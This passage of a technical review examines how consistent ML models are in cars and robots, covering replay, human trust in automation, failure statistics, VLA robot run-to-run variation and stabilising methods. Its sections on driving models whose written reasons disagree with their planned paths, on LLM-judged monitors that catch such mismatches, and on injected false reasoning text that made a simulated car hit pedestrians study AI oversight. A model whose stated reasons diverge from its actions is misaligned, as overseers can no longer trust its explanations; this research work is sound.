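Most of these take up almost no space (a seed is a single number), but sensor data takes up a lot. One full-HD colour camera at 30 images a second produces about 670 GB an hour without compression. Compression discards detail, so the replayed image differs slightly from the one the model received, and an object near the threshold may get a different label. A car can instead keep an uncompressed copy of the last 30 seconds, which takes about 5.6 GB per camera, and save it permanently only after a crash or hard braking. That would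 have covered the whole Tempe sequence, but if an error causes harm minutes later, the car would already have overwritten the data from when the error occurred.

Even in a perfect replay, the model's actions don't change its later inputs. If the repaired model brakes two seconds earlier, the recorded images still show the car approaching at full speed. The engineers have to simulate everything after that point, which introduces the simulation's errors into the investigation.

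### People who supervise the machine

Many machines with an AI component still depend on a person to step in, so the effect of inconsistent behaviour on that person matters. Experiments on decision aids partly support the common claim that erratic automation destroys trust and leads people to ignore it or switch it off. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 120 missions, with advice from a software aid that was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for the others.

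People with the less reliable aid trusted it less, decided more slowly and more often rejected advice that was right. People with the better aid more often accepted advice that was wrong. When the display also showed how the aid had calculated its scores, only the extra rejections disappeared.

Trust may also fall further than the errors justify. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may be worse than no aid.

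These results concern how often automation is wrong, not whether unsteady automation is worse than steady automation. An older experiment did test that, and its results suggest the opposite. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

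After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing when it failed. The changing automation had apparently kept the others alert. People who only had to monitor noticed failures efficiently either way, so the effect depended on being busy with something else.

The experiment measured vigilance and the later ones measured trust, so the findings are compatible. Inconsistency may make a supervisor both trust a machine less and watch it more closely. Closer watching helps a driver who must catch a rare failure, but rejecting good advice hurts an operator whose job is to use it.

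The effect of second-by-second unsteadiness on a supervisor's attention is still an open question. The 1993 experiment does not show that flicker keeps drivers safe, because its automation was poor for ten minutes at a time, which gave people time to notice. A detector that loses a pedestrian for 0.3 seconds gives a driver almost nothing to notice, and the car may show no sign of it. The study is also small and more than 30 years old. Gegoff and colleagues did not repeat its test, because each of their participants had an aid with one fixed reliability throughout.

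The Tesla tests suggest a problem that neither experiment covers. Cars 1 and 2 were each predictable near the cones, but Car 1 always steered around them and Car 2 never did. A driver who had learned from Car 1 that Autopilot handles cones would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been wrong in Car 2. An overnight software update can cause the same problem in a driver's own car. The owner of Car 2 had not yet used Autopilot with the software that the researchers tested, so his experience with the previous version might have misled him. He could not have relied on the car's warnings, since it headed for the cones in all ten trials but sounded an alarm in only three.

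### Hardware also fails at random

A reasonable objection is that engineers already certify machines with parts that fail at random, such as chips, valves and relays, and functional safety has dealt with these failures for decades. If random failures in a relay are acceptable at a low enough rate, random failures in a model should be too.

The objection is right about randomness itself. Functional safety allows for parts that sometimes fail, but it requires engineers to know roughly how often a part fails and whether several parts are likely to fail together.

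Chip makers measure failure rates by running large numbers of chips for thousands of hours, often at high temperature to speed up wear. They can then estimate the rate in normal use because the main influences, such as heat and voltage, are few and well understood. The equivalent measurement on a single scene is easy for a model with a random step, because each run with a new seed is an independent draw. These runs give cleaner data than most hardware tests, and the statistics for clean test runs apply exactly.

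A model's overall failure rate depends on the mixture of scenes it encounters. Suppose a model fails in 0.01% of ordinary scenes and 2% of scenes with heavy rain at night. If rainy nights make up 1% of driving, the overall failure rate is 0.03%. If the company expands to a city where they make up 20%, the rate rises to 0.41%, about 14 times as high, although the model hasn't changed. Engineers can measure the rate for each kind of scene they have thought of, but they still have to assume that the data covers all the important ways in which new situations will differ. The National Academies report points out that this assumption can't be checked before deployment.

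Updates also make earlier failure data less useful. Evidence about a type of relay accumulates over the years because its failure rate stays the same, but a retrained model is a new part, and its predecessor's failure rate is only a rough guide. The three Teslas had at least three software versions between them during 11 days of testing.

The assumption of independence holds even less well. If a chip fails once in 10,000 hours, two independent chips fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Engineers add an allowance for shared causes, such as overheating or a power surge, but it is usually small for well-separated hardware. Two copies of one model see the same scenes, and any scene can make both fail. Suppose each copy fails in one scene out of 1,000, and when one fails, the other also fails 80% of the time. Both then fail in 0.8 scenes out of 1,000, so the second copy prevents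 a fifth of the failures, compared with 99.9% for an independent copy.

Using a different random seed in each copy of a model doesn't make the copies' failures independent, because some scenes are harder than others. Suppose a model fails half the time in 1% of scenes and never in the rest, for an average failure rate of 0.5%. Two copies with different seeds both fail in a quarter of the hard scenes, or 0.25% of all scenes. Multiplying the average rate by itself gives 0.0025%, which is a hundred times too low.

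Hardware failures are also easier to notice than model errors. A dead sensor sends no signal, and memory with error checking reports a corrupted value, so a controller can switch to its fallback. A model that misses a pedestrian sends an output that looks normal but is wrong.

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their training gives little weight to rare events and they can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. It recommended measuring accuracy separately for each scenario, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. Engineers could then treat models more like hardware, at least in the scenarios measured. Most of these objections apply equally to a deterministic model, which also encounters unfamiliar scenes and makes the same errors in every copy. Making a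 model repeatable therefore makes testing, comparison and replay easier, but doesn't establish how often the model will fail.

The hardware comparison works best for a machine with a narrow task in a stable environment. The model at ENEOS reads instruments on one distillation column and has run for more than four years, or about 35,000 hours. Even if it had made no dangerous errors in that time, this would establish with 95% confidence only that such errors occur less than about once every 16 months of operation. The strictest functional safety targets for equipment in continuous use require fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. For hardware, engineers reach such figures mainly by combining the measured failure rates of independent parts.

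## How consistent are robots and vehicles run by language-capable models?

Vision-language-action models are less consistent than one would expect from their average success rates. When researchers ran a leading robot model three times on each of many simulated scenes, it succeeded on some runs and failed on others in 39% to 60% of the scenes. Rewording an instruction can reduce such a model's successes by about a quarter. In a test of a driving model, about one path in four did not match the reason the model gave, even when that reason was sound. Most of this evidence comes from simulation or recorded drives.

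### From images and an instruction to a movement

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran several models on a low-cost robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One was π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, which works as follows:

1. Two cameras, one facing the table and one on the gripper, each supply an image. Sensors supply the positions of the arm's six joints.
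2. A vision-language model, which holds most of π0.5's 4.1 billion weights, turns the images and the written instruction into numbers that represent the scene and the task.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps until they form a plausible movement for that scene and task.
4. The result is an action chunk of 50 successive arm positions. At 30 positions a second, the arm carries it out in 1.7 seconds.
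5. The arm waits while the model computes the next chunk from new images.

In this setup, the arm doesn't react to anything during a chunk. If someone reaches into the workspace just after the cameras take their images, the arm will not respond for at least 1.7 seconds. Driving models replan more often. Each path from NVIDIA's Alpamayo covers the next 6.4 seconds, but the model can produce a new one every tenth of a second, so the car follows only the start of each path.

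The random numbers let the model choose among several good ways to do a task, such as going around a cup on the left or the right, so the same scene can lead to different movements. A model without a random step might learn the average of the two paths and hit the cup.

A new chunk can also contradict the last one, because the action expert starts each chunk from new random numbers. An arm that has begun to pass the cup on the left may receive a chunk that passes it on the right. Usually the new images show the arm already on the left, which makes the left the better choice. Contradictions are therefore most likely early on, while both ways are still open. A car at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 m between plans, so both ways can stay open for many plans. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber report that Alpamayo's written reasoning switched between conflicting decisions, such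 as turning left and turning right, on consecutive steps. Engineers can reduce jumps between chunks by joining them smoothly.

The wording of the instruction is another source of inconsistency, because two differently worded sentences with the same meaning give the model different numerical inputs. The last source is conflict between the reasons the model writes and the movements it commands.

### Repeating the same task

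*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how random sampling affects outcomes. The researchers ran π0.5 three times on each scene in four simulated tasks. The outcomes of the three runs differed in 60% of scenes for a hammering task, and in 51%, 39% and 43% for the other tasks. When the researchers also fixed the random numbers, the three runs had the same outcome in all 100 scenes they checked, so the disagreement came from the model's sampling.

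The model succeeded in 54% of its runs on the hammering task. If every scene had been equally hard, the three runs per scene would have disagreed in about 75% of scenes (1 − 0.54³ − 0.46³). They disagreed in 60%, so some scenes were reliably easy or reliably hard, but in most the outcome depended partly on chance.

Variation between runs makes improvements easy to overestimate. Sheng and colleagues tested a program that takes over when a robot arm stalls, and 63.5% of the runs that had failed without it succeeded with it. But 43.2% of the failed runs also succeeded when the researchers reran them without the program. The average success rate also varied by 14.5 percentage points over eleven rounds with the same 108 scenes and identical code. The researchers would have expected about 9 points of variation from chance and could not explain the rest.

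Other simulation studies found smaller effects on averages. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated one experiment on the robot model GR00T-N1.5 ten times, with the same scenes but new random numbers. Even with many trials per experiment, the average success rate moved by 2–3%, enough to reverse a close comparison between two models. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), one measured effect on π0.5 fell from 7 percentage points to 3 when the test was repeated with fresh sampling, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The larger effects remained.

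Fixing a model's random numbers doesn't make its results repeatable if the simulator also varies. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published model on simulated household tasks, using the published weights and seeds. The new scores differed from the published ones by more than 27% on three tasks. The paper suggests the cause may be small changes between runs in lighting, shadows or the look of objects, which would also occur in a physical home.

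Cowling ran tests on a physical robot arm, each with ten attempts, one for each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice, the two results differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. For example, a version of π0.5 scored 6 and then 8. Two sets of ten coin tosses differ by about 1.8 heads on average, so chance alone could explain most of that difference. These repeats can't isolate the effect of the model's sampling, because a person put the balls back by hand each time and the light varied.

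A smaller vision-language-action model, SmolVLA, never started moving the arm in 94 of 200 attempts because it kept commanding positions close to the starting one. Cowling found a likely cause in another model with the same problem, Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions. The recorded demonstrations it learned from began with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. After Cowling cut these pauses, Diffusion Policy failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts, down from 106 of 110.

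A robot that starts late can be dangerous. When SmolVLA did start moving, it took more than 16 seconds to do so in about one case in ten. A person who has watched a motionless arm for 15 seconds could reasonably assume that it is off and reach in.

Repeated tests on physical robots are rare mainly because they take so long. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each with seven models, or over 20 hours of robot time, but the researchers could still test each model only once on each variant of a task. So the results, like those of the packaging test at the Siemens factory, can't show how consistent each model was.

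### Rewording the instruction

Developers often train a robot with a single sentence for each task. Cowling's π0.5, for example, received the same instruction in every demonstration and every test. A warehouse operator would not always use the same words.

LIBERO-Para, a simulated test, rewords the instructions for a standard set of tabletop tasks. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), models that succeed on 97–99% of the tasks with the standard wording succeed on only 46–76% with the rewordings. π0.5 fell from 97.6% to 71.4%. CoBoVLA, a much smaller model that separates understanding the instruction from controlling the arm, did worse than π0.5 with the standard wording (91.4%) but better with the rewordings (81.1%), though its developers used their own test procedure.

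An earlier study, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), seems to contradict this. Fei, Wang and colleagues found that robot models were largely insensitive to changes in the instruction, while modest changes in camera viewpoint or the robot's starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%. But further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction completely. If a scene allows only one sensible task, a model can learn to recognise the task from the picture without using the instruction.

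*Colosseum V2* (2026) reports a test that separates the two explanations. The success rate of a two-armed π0.5 fell by 64% when the instruction was reworded, 72% when it was removed, 88% when it was replaced with the instruction for another task, and 91% when it was replaced with random words, all relative to its rate with the normal instruction. π0.5 therefore did use the words, and rewording the instruction lowered its success rate nearly as much as removing it. ACT, which takes no language input in Cowling's tests, was almost unaffected by rewording.

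*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a physical robot was given six tasks with the same arrangement of four objects, so only the instruction indicated which task to do. The unmodified model made the same movement whatever the instruction and succeeded in 0% of attempts with both the standard and an unfamiliar wording. A modified version succeeded in 50% of attempts with the standard wording and 40% with the unfamiliar one.

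### Scoring the reliability of an agent

Comparing these results requires a common scale. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures for software agents, which do tasks such as looking up information or changing a booking. The measures cover consistency between identical runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and the severity of failures. Three of the twelve transfer easily to robots.

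Sheng and colleagues' three runs per scene can be used to calculate the consistency score, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate. A scene scores 1 if all three runs agree. If only two agree, the success rate is 1/3 or 2/3 and the scene scores 1/9. The runs disagreed in 60% of scenes for the hammering task, so it scores 0.40 + 0.60/9 = 0.47. The most consistent of the four tasks scores 0.65.

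Those scores overstate consistency, because a few runs can agree by luck. A robot with an even chance of success on every scene should score 0, but on average it scores 0.33 with three runs and 0.2 with the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

The robustness score for wording is the success rate with reworded instructions divided by the rate with the standard wording, capped at 1. π0.5 scores 71.4/97.6 = 0.73 on the simulated tabletop tasks, and CoBoVLA scores 0.89. A model that ignores its instructions would score 1, so testers should also give the robot an instruction for a different task and check that its behaviour changes.

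The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs that break a rule and the average severity of those violations, which ranges from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but severe failures, but the score itself can still hide them. A robot that breaks a rule in 4% of runs with low severity scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a rule in 1% of runs with the highest severity. Testers would need to report the two factors separately for a machine that can injure people.

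Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly, although the models became much more capable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Most models still worked well despite technical faults such as a failed connection, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely.

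These agents worked with databases and websites, so their scores don't directly measure how consistent robots are. They also ran at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, whereas π0.5 samples by design. But agents need to be more reliable when nobody reviews their output before it takes effect, and this recommendation applies even more strongly to machines. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A robot arm that carries out each chunk as soon as it arrives is operating as an autonomous system.

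### When the written reason and the path disagree

Unlike other driving models, one that explains itself can be checked by comparing its explanation with its path. If Alpamayo writes "change lane left" and its path stays in the lane, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested how well this check works. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives and collected 150 written reasons, each paired with the path that came with it.

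They first judged the reasons without looking at the paths. A reason counted as reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the claims justified the manoeuvre. 100 of the 150 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 contained a claim that the scene did not support, such as naming a car in the next lane as the vehicle ahead. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, such as moving left towards an oncoming car, and six were illogical. Some failed on two counts.

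Reliability depended on the type of decision. The model's reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases and 40 of 52 car-following cases, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of giving way. The model was weakest when it had to judge the layout of the lanes or whether a gap was free, and these decisions are also the most likely to bring the vehicle close to other road users.

Yu and colleagues then compared the 100 reliable reasons with their paths:

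| | Path safe | Path unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path matches the reason | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| Path does not match | 19 | 7 | 27% |

The numbers are small, but the association is probably real. If mismatches were unrelated to safety, seven or more of the nine unsafe paths would fall among the 26 mismatches only about one time in 1,000 by chance.

The 26% mismatch rate is lower than the rate Manalu and colleagues found for the same model when they checked only left and right movements. Yu and colleagues included easy cases, such as staying in a lane, and judged each path relative to the road.

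### A monitor that checks the path against the reason

Yu and colleagues built three monitors to find the mismatches automatically. The simplest converts the reason and the path into fixed labels such as "turn left" and compares them. The second gives a language model the written reason and a list of the path's points, relative to the car's starting position and direction, and asks it to score the match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

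The second monitor has trouble with bends. In one scene, Alpamayo's stated reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane centre, the car did move left, from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left. The third monitor, which the researchers call lane-aware, finds the lane on a detailed map that best fits the path and adds the car's distances from the lane centre to the list.

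They tested the second and third monitors with four models as the judge and measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches caught. A perfect monitor has an F1 score of 1. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor caught 21 mismatches, missed 5 and raised 4 false alarms, so its F1 score was 2 × 21/(2 × 21 + 4 + 5) = 0.82.

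| Monitor | F1 score | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms on 74 matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 0.38 | 9 | 13 |
| Language model with the path alone | 0.56–0.62 | 18–22 | 15–28 |
| Lane-aware | 0.65–0.82 | 21–23 | 4–22 |

The monitor is much less precise as a detector of danger. The lane-aware version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths with every judge, but also 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones. Even with the best judge, only 7 of its 25 alarms concerned an unsafe path. At that judge's false-alarm rate, a car that replans ten times a second would get about two false alarms a second. The rate in ordinary driving could be quite different, because Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety. For one judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of mismatch alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

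An unsafe path can still match its reason, because a reason such as "keep lane" doesn't specify the speed or the distance to other road users. Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their reasons, as did five of 15 in a separate set from hazardous scenes, where all the reasons were reliable. The monitor also depends on the reason being reliable, so a car that wrongly takes the lane ahead to be clear and accelerates would pass the check. A third of the pairs had unreliable reasons, and people had to sort those pairs out by hand.

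Speed is another obstacle. The larger of the two open models used as judges took 3.75 seconds per check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 m, and the smaller one took about 30 seconds. Only Jev, a commercial model that outputs a choice without generating text, came close to the required tenth of a second. However, it had the lowest F1 score of the four, 0.65, and raised 22 false alarms. The researchers did not time Claude Opus 5.5.

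One person labelled most of the pairs, and a second person agreed on nearly all of the ten that both labelled. On the hazardous scenes, they agreed on whether the reason was reliable in only 13 of 19 cases. A newer version of Alpamayo, released in August 2026, may behave differently. Yu and colleagues caution that their rates describe this test, not cars on the road.

### Does the reason control the movement?

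A model's written reason may match the path it plans without influencing that path, since both could follow separately from the same camera images. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this influence in a driving simulator by replacing the reason with a different text while keeping the images and random numbers the same. As a control, they replaced the reason with an identical copy, which changed nothing.

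Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, a text about a stopped car ahead made it slow down, and after 5.9 seconds it had driven 20.1 m less than normal. The researchers also inserted a text stating that the road was clear when it was not. The car then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. When it used its own reasoning, the car had stopped every time. The text may have less influence on real roads, because NVIDIA did not train Alpamayo on images from this simulator.

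Another driving model, ORION, gave reasons that agreed with its changes of speed more often than Alpamayo's did in most situations, but the meaning of those reasons did not control the changes. One reason made the car plan a shorter path at about 82% of steps. Shuffling its words into nonsense had the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. A mismatch monitor would therefore rate ORION as more trustworthy than Alpamayo, although ORION's reasons explain less about its driving.

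The two designs fail in different ways. If the car acts on the reason, a false reason can cause a crash, and a third of the reasons that Yu and colleagues collected were unreliable. If it doesn't, such errors are less likely to affect the car, but engineers can't use the reason to explain or predict what the car does. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and Rao (2026) found the same gap between reasoning and planning across 13 models. Models that answered questions about cause and effect in a traffic scene more accurately did not plan more accurate paths.

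The model's written reason can still be a useful warning sign. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog, darkness or glare to images from 1,996 recorded drives and compared the output of Alpamayo R1, an earlier version, with its output for the clean images, using the same random seed. Noise typical of an ordinary camera changed the written reason in 18% of cases, and the heaviest noise in 53%. Nearly all the changes involved a different action or object, not just different words. For example, the reason changed from keeping distance from the car ahead to continuing to drive because nothing needed attention.

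When the reason changed, the path shifted by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when it did not. These figures combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, so they are not distances between the two paths at one moment. If the gap were the same at every point, it would be about 2.7 m when the reason changed and 0.5 m when it did not. The average error relative to the human driver's path rose much less, from 2.00 m on clean images to 2.30 m with the heaviest noise. Many of the changed paths were therefore about as good on average as the originals, though a few could have been dangerous without raising the average much.

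With mild noise, checking for a changed reason caught 79% of the large shifts in the path and gave false alarms in 4% of the other cases. With heavy noise, it caught 63% and gave false alarms in 27%. A car on the road has no clean copy of its images to compare with, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the reasons from consecutive moments, but they have not yet tested this.

### Simulators and physical machines

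None of the driving experiments above put a car on a road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj replayed recorded images, so the model's errors could not build up as they might in a closed loop. Yu and colleagues let the model drive in a simulator, but their monitor only checked recorded outputs, so the researchers don't know whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer.

The robot results are closer to physical use, though the best-controlled measurements still come from simulators, where researchers can recreate a scene exactly. *Colosseum V2* compared simulated and physical results on five tasks. The simulator did not predict the physical success rates well, but it showed which disturbances reduced performance more. The simulator's 64% loss from rewording is therefore better evidence that wording matters than of how much it would matter on a particular robot.

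*SAFE* (2025) reported that most leading models of that time succeeded 30% to 60% of the time on physical robots when given instructions they had not seen in training. Cowling's π0.5, trained for one task with 200 demonstrations, succeeded 73% of the time, while ACT, trained only on those demonstrations, succeeded 88% of the time. Cowling's results cover one arm and one task, but they show that a larger, language-capable model isn't necessarily more dependable for a fixed job.

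A good consistency result for a model on a physical robot would not be enough to determine how safe the robot is. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that errors can enter when information passes from the sensors to the model or from the model to the controls. A robot with a consistency score of 0.47 behind a fence that cuts its power when someone enters could be safer than one with a score of 0.95 working beside people.

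## How can the model itself be made steadier?

Engineers can make a model steadier by giving it more past frames, changing how they train it, combining several models or votes, or linking each new plan to the last one. These methods can steady outputs when inputs differ slightly, while deterministic inference guarantees the same output only for identical inputs. Unlike external filters and checks, they change what the model itself outputs. Each method increases computing time, reduces accuracy or slows reactions.

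### Using several past frames

A detector that uses one frame at a time will probably miss a pedestrian if that frame is blurred. A multi-frame model also receives earlier images, or the features it extracted from them, and learns how much weight to give each. *RCT-AD* (2026), for example, describes a driving planner that passes a sequence of past features through a network with memory before planning a path.

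The simplest version gives every frame's score equal weight in an average. In the earlier example of a distant pedestrian, single scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 and fell below the threshold about one time in four. The average of nine independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.03/√9 = 0.01, so it falls below the threshold about one time in 44. The gain is smaller in real video because scores from neighbouring frames are not independent.

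Giving a planner more history can reduce collisions, but only up to a point. *REINS* (2026) tested a planner that uses past traffic movements to predict future ones. In simulated highway driving, its collision rate was 5.67% with six past time steps and 9.34% with two or fewer, which were too few to show slow patterns such as a car drifting out of its lane. With ten or more steps, the rate was about 40% higher than at the best setting.

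A model that is given past data can also learn a shortcut. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so a model trained to imitate them can score well by continuing the car's current motion and making little use of the cameras. Researchers call this the copycat problem. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one remedy, hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. But a model may then learn another shortcut. When the developers of the drone controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) withheld its last speed command, it relied on the measured speed instead.

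### Training for consistent outputs

In consistency training, developers give the model an input and a slightly altered copy, such as the next video frame, and penalise any difference between the two outputs:

total loss = task error + λ × difference between the outputs

A larger λ makes the model steadier but gives accuracy less weight. The task error has to stay in the formula, because without it a model that always gave the same output would have no penalty.

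The penalty could also teach the model to ignore real changes. *Time2General* (2026), which covers models that label every pixel of a video, avoids this by applying the penalty only where the correct label is the same in both frames. The method therefore needs labelled video, which is expensive to produce. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) similarly measures steadiness only on pixels whose true label stays the same over several frames, and reports how many of them also keep the same predicted label. This removes most of the apparent flicker that a moving camera causes.

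Adding too much noise during training can make a planner worse. In *Don't Shake the Wheel*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a driving planner's internal description of nearby objects during training, and trained a small extra network to remove it. They then replayed recorded drives and counted a plan as a collision if it overlapped another road user. Without noise, 0.11% of plans collided. The rate was 0.09% at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.22% at a level of 0.3, compared with 0.14% for a planner with none of their additions. The test set has about 6,000 moments, so mild noise led to roughly one fewer collision than no noise, and heavy noise to about seven more.

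### Averaging several models

D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a model that differ only in their random seed often disagree. An ensemble reduces this disagreement by averaging the scores of several copies. Suppose that, in one scene, the correct label leads by 0.2 on average across copies, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single copy gets the scene wrong 16% of the time. The average of four copies has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is wrong 2% of the time. Two single copies would disagree on this scene 27% of the time, while two ensembles of four would disagree about 4% of the time.

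If the wrong label leads by 0.2 on average instead, the ensemble is wrong 98% of the time, compared with 84% for a single copy. Averaging makes the outputs steadier in both cases, but more accurate only where most copies are already right. It also takes four times as much computation.

Averaging the models' weights instead of their outputs avoids having to run every model. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that this reduced negative flips as much as an ordinary ensemble did. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, trained two versions of a driving planner from the same starting weights and then averaged their weights. On plans four to six seconds ahead, the two versions had collision rates of 1.24% and 1.35%, and the averaged model had a rate of 1.19%. The averaged model's successive plans were also slightly closer together.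 The common starting point matters because two unrelated networks may store the same skill in different weights, so averaging them would usually produce a useless model.

### Voting over noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing is the only method here that comes with a proof. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and outputs the most common label. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the vote is certain not to change for any change to the input smaller than

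R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, p_B is the probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.32 is small for an image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening all of them by a quarter of one of the 256 brightness levels exceeds this radius. A slight camera movement that changes one pixel at the edge of a dark coat by 0.5 in each colour produces a change of size 0.87. Most frame-to-frame changes that cause flicker therefore fall outside the guarantee.

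*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that randomized smoothing gave correct labels with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs. A larger σ, the standard deviation of the added noise, can extend the radius but hides more detail. At σ = 0.25, the noise typically changes each pixel value by about 64 brightness levels, which could hide a distant pedestrian.

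The system can only estimate p_A from the votes. Even if all 100 votes agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A is only about 93%, which limits the radius to about 0.37. The votes also take time. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, 100 runs in sequence take a second. Because the votes are random, a near-tie can come out differently when the vote is repeated, unless engineers fix the seed.

The guarantee also covers changes that should alter the label. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels a dark road "clear" with a radius of 0.32. A pedestrian in dark clothes then appears in the distance, covering 50 pixels and changing each of their three colour values by 0.02. The size of this change is 0.02 × √150 = 0.24, which is within the radius, so the label is certain to stay "clear".

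### Planners that take their last plan into account

Song and colleagues designed a momentum-aware planner, MomAD, to stop a car from switching back and forth between candidate paths with nearly equal scores:

1. It produces 18 candidate paths, six each for turning left, turning right and going straight, and converts them to the coordinates of its previous path, because the car has moved since then.
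2. It measures how far each one strays from the previous path, using the Hausdorff distance. This is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other.
3. It picks the closest candidate and combines the model's internal representation of it with stored representations of the previous candidates.
4. It generates and scores new candidates from the result, and follows the highest-scoring one.

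If the previous path passed 1.5 m to the left of an obstacle, a candidate that passes 1.3 m to the left deviates from that path by about 0.2 m, and one that passes 1.5 m to the right deviates by about 3 m. The planner can still switch sides, because its last step uses the scores.

Song and colleagues also introduced a measure of steadiness, trajectory prediction consistency (TPC). It measures how far apart, in metres, two successive plans place the car at the future moments both plans cover, so lower is steadier. A TPC of 0 means that each plan continues the last one exactly, but a planner that never changed course to avoid anything would also score 0.

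For plans six seconds ahead in scenes with turns, MomAD had a TPC of 1.93 m, compared with 2.90 m for SparseDrive, the planner it builds on. The collision rate fell from 2.57% to 2.31%, a relative reduction of about 10%. (The paper's abstract gives 26%, apparently a misreading of the 0.26-point difference.) Across all the recorded drives, with plans up to three seconds ahead, MomAD was slightly steadier but collided slightly more often (0.09% compared with 0.08%). In a closed-loop simulator, it successfully completed 18.1% of 220 routes, about three more than SparseDrive. It ran at 7.8 frames per second instead of 9.0, which adds about 17 milliseconds per plan.

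*SanD-Planner* (2026) describes a robot navigation planner that receives the speeds from its previous plan. When the developers removed this input, the robot often hit symmetrical obstacles such as pillars because it kept switching between passing on the left and on the right.

However, a steadier plan isn't always safer. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), extra training data improved a planner's scores for avoiding collisions in difficult scenes by 4.7 points, while its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3. The effect of unsteady inputs depends on the software that receives them. *Closing the Loop* (2025) tested two planners that rely on predictions of other vehicles' movements. When the predictions fluctuated, one planner drove jerkily, and the other was less affected.

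### Joining a robot's action chunks

A robot arm can jerk when one action chunk replaces another if the model generates each chunk from new random numbers. An early remedy, temporal ensembling, is to request new chunks before the old ones finish and average the overlapping predictions. This smooths small differences but fails when one chunk steers the arm to the left of a cup and the next steers it to the right, because the averaged path hits the cup.

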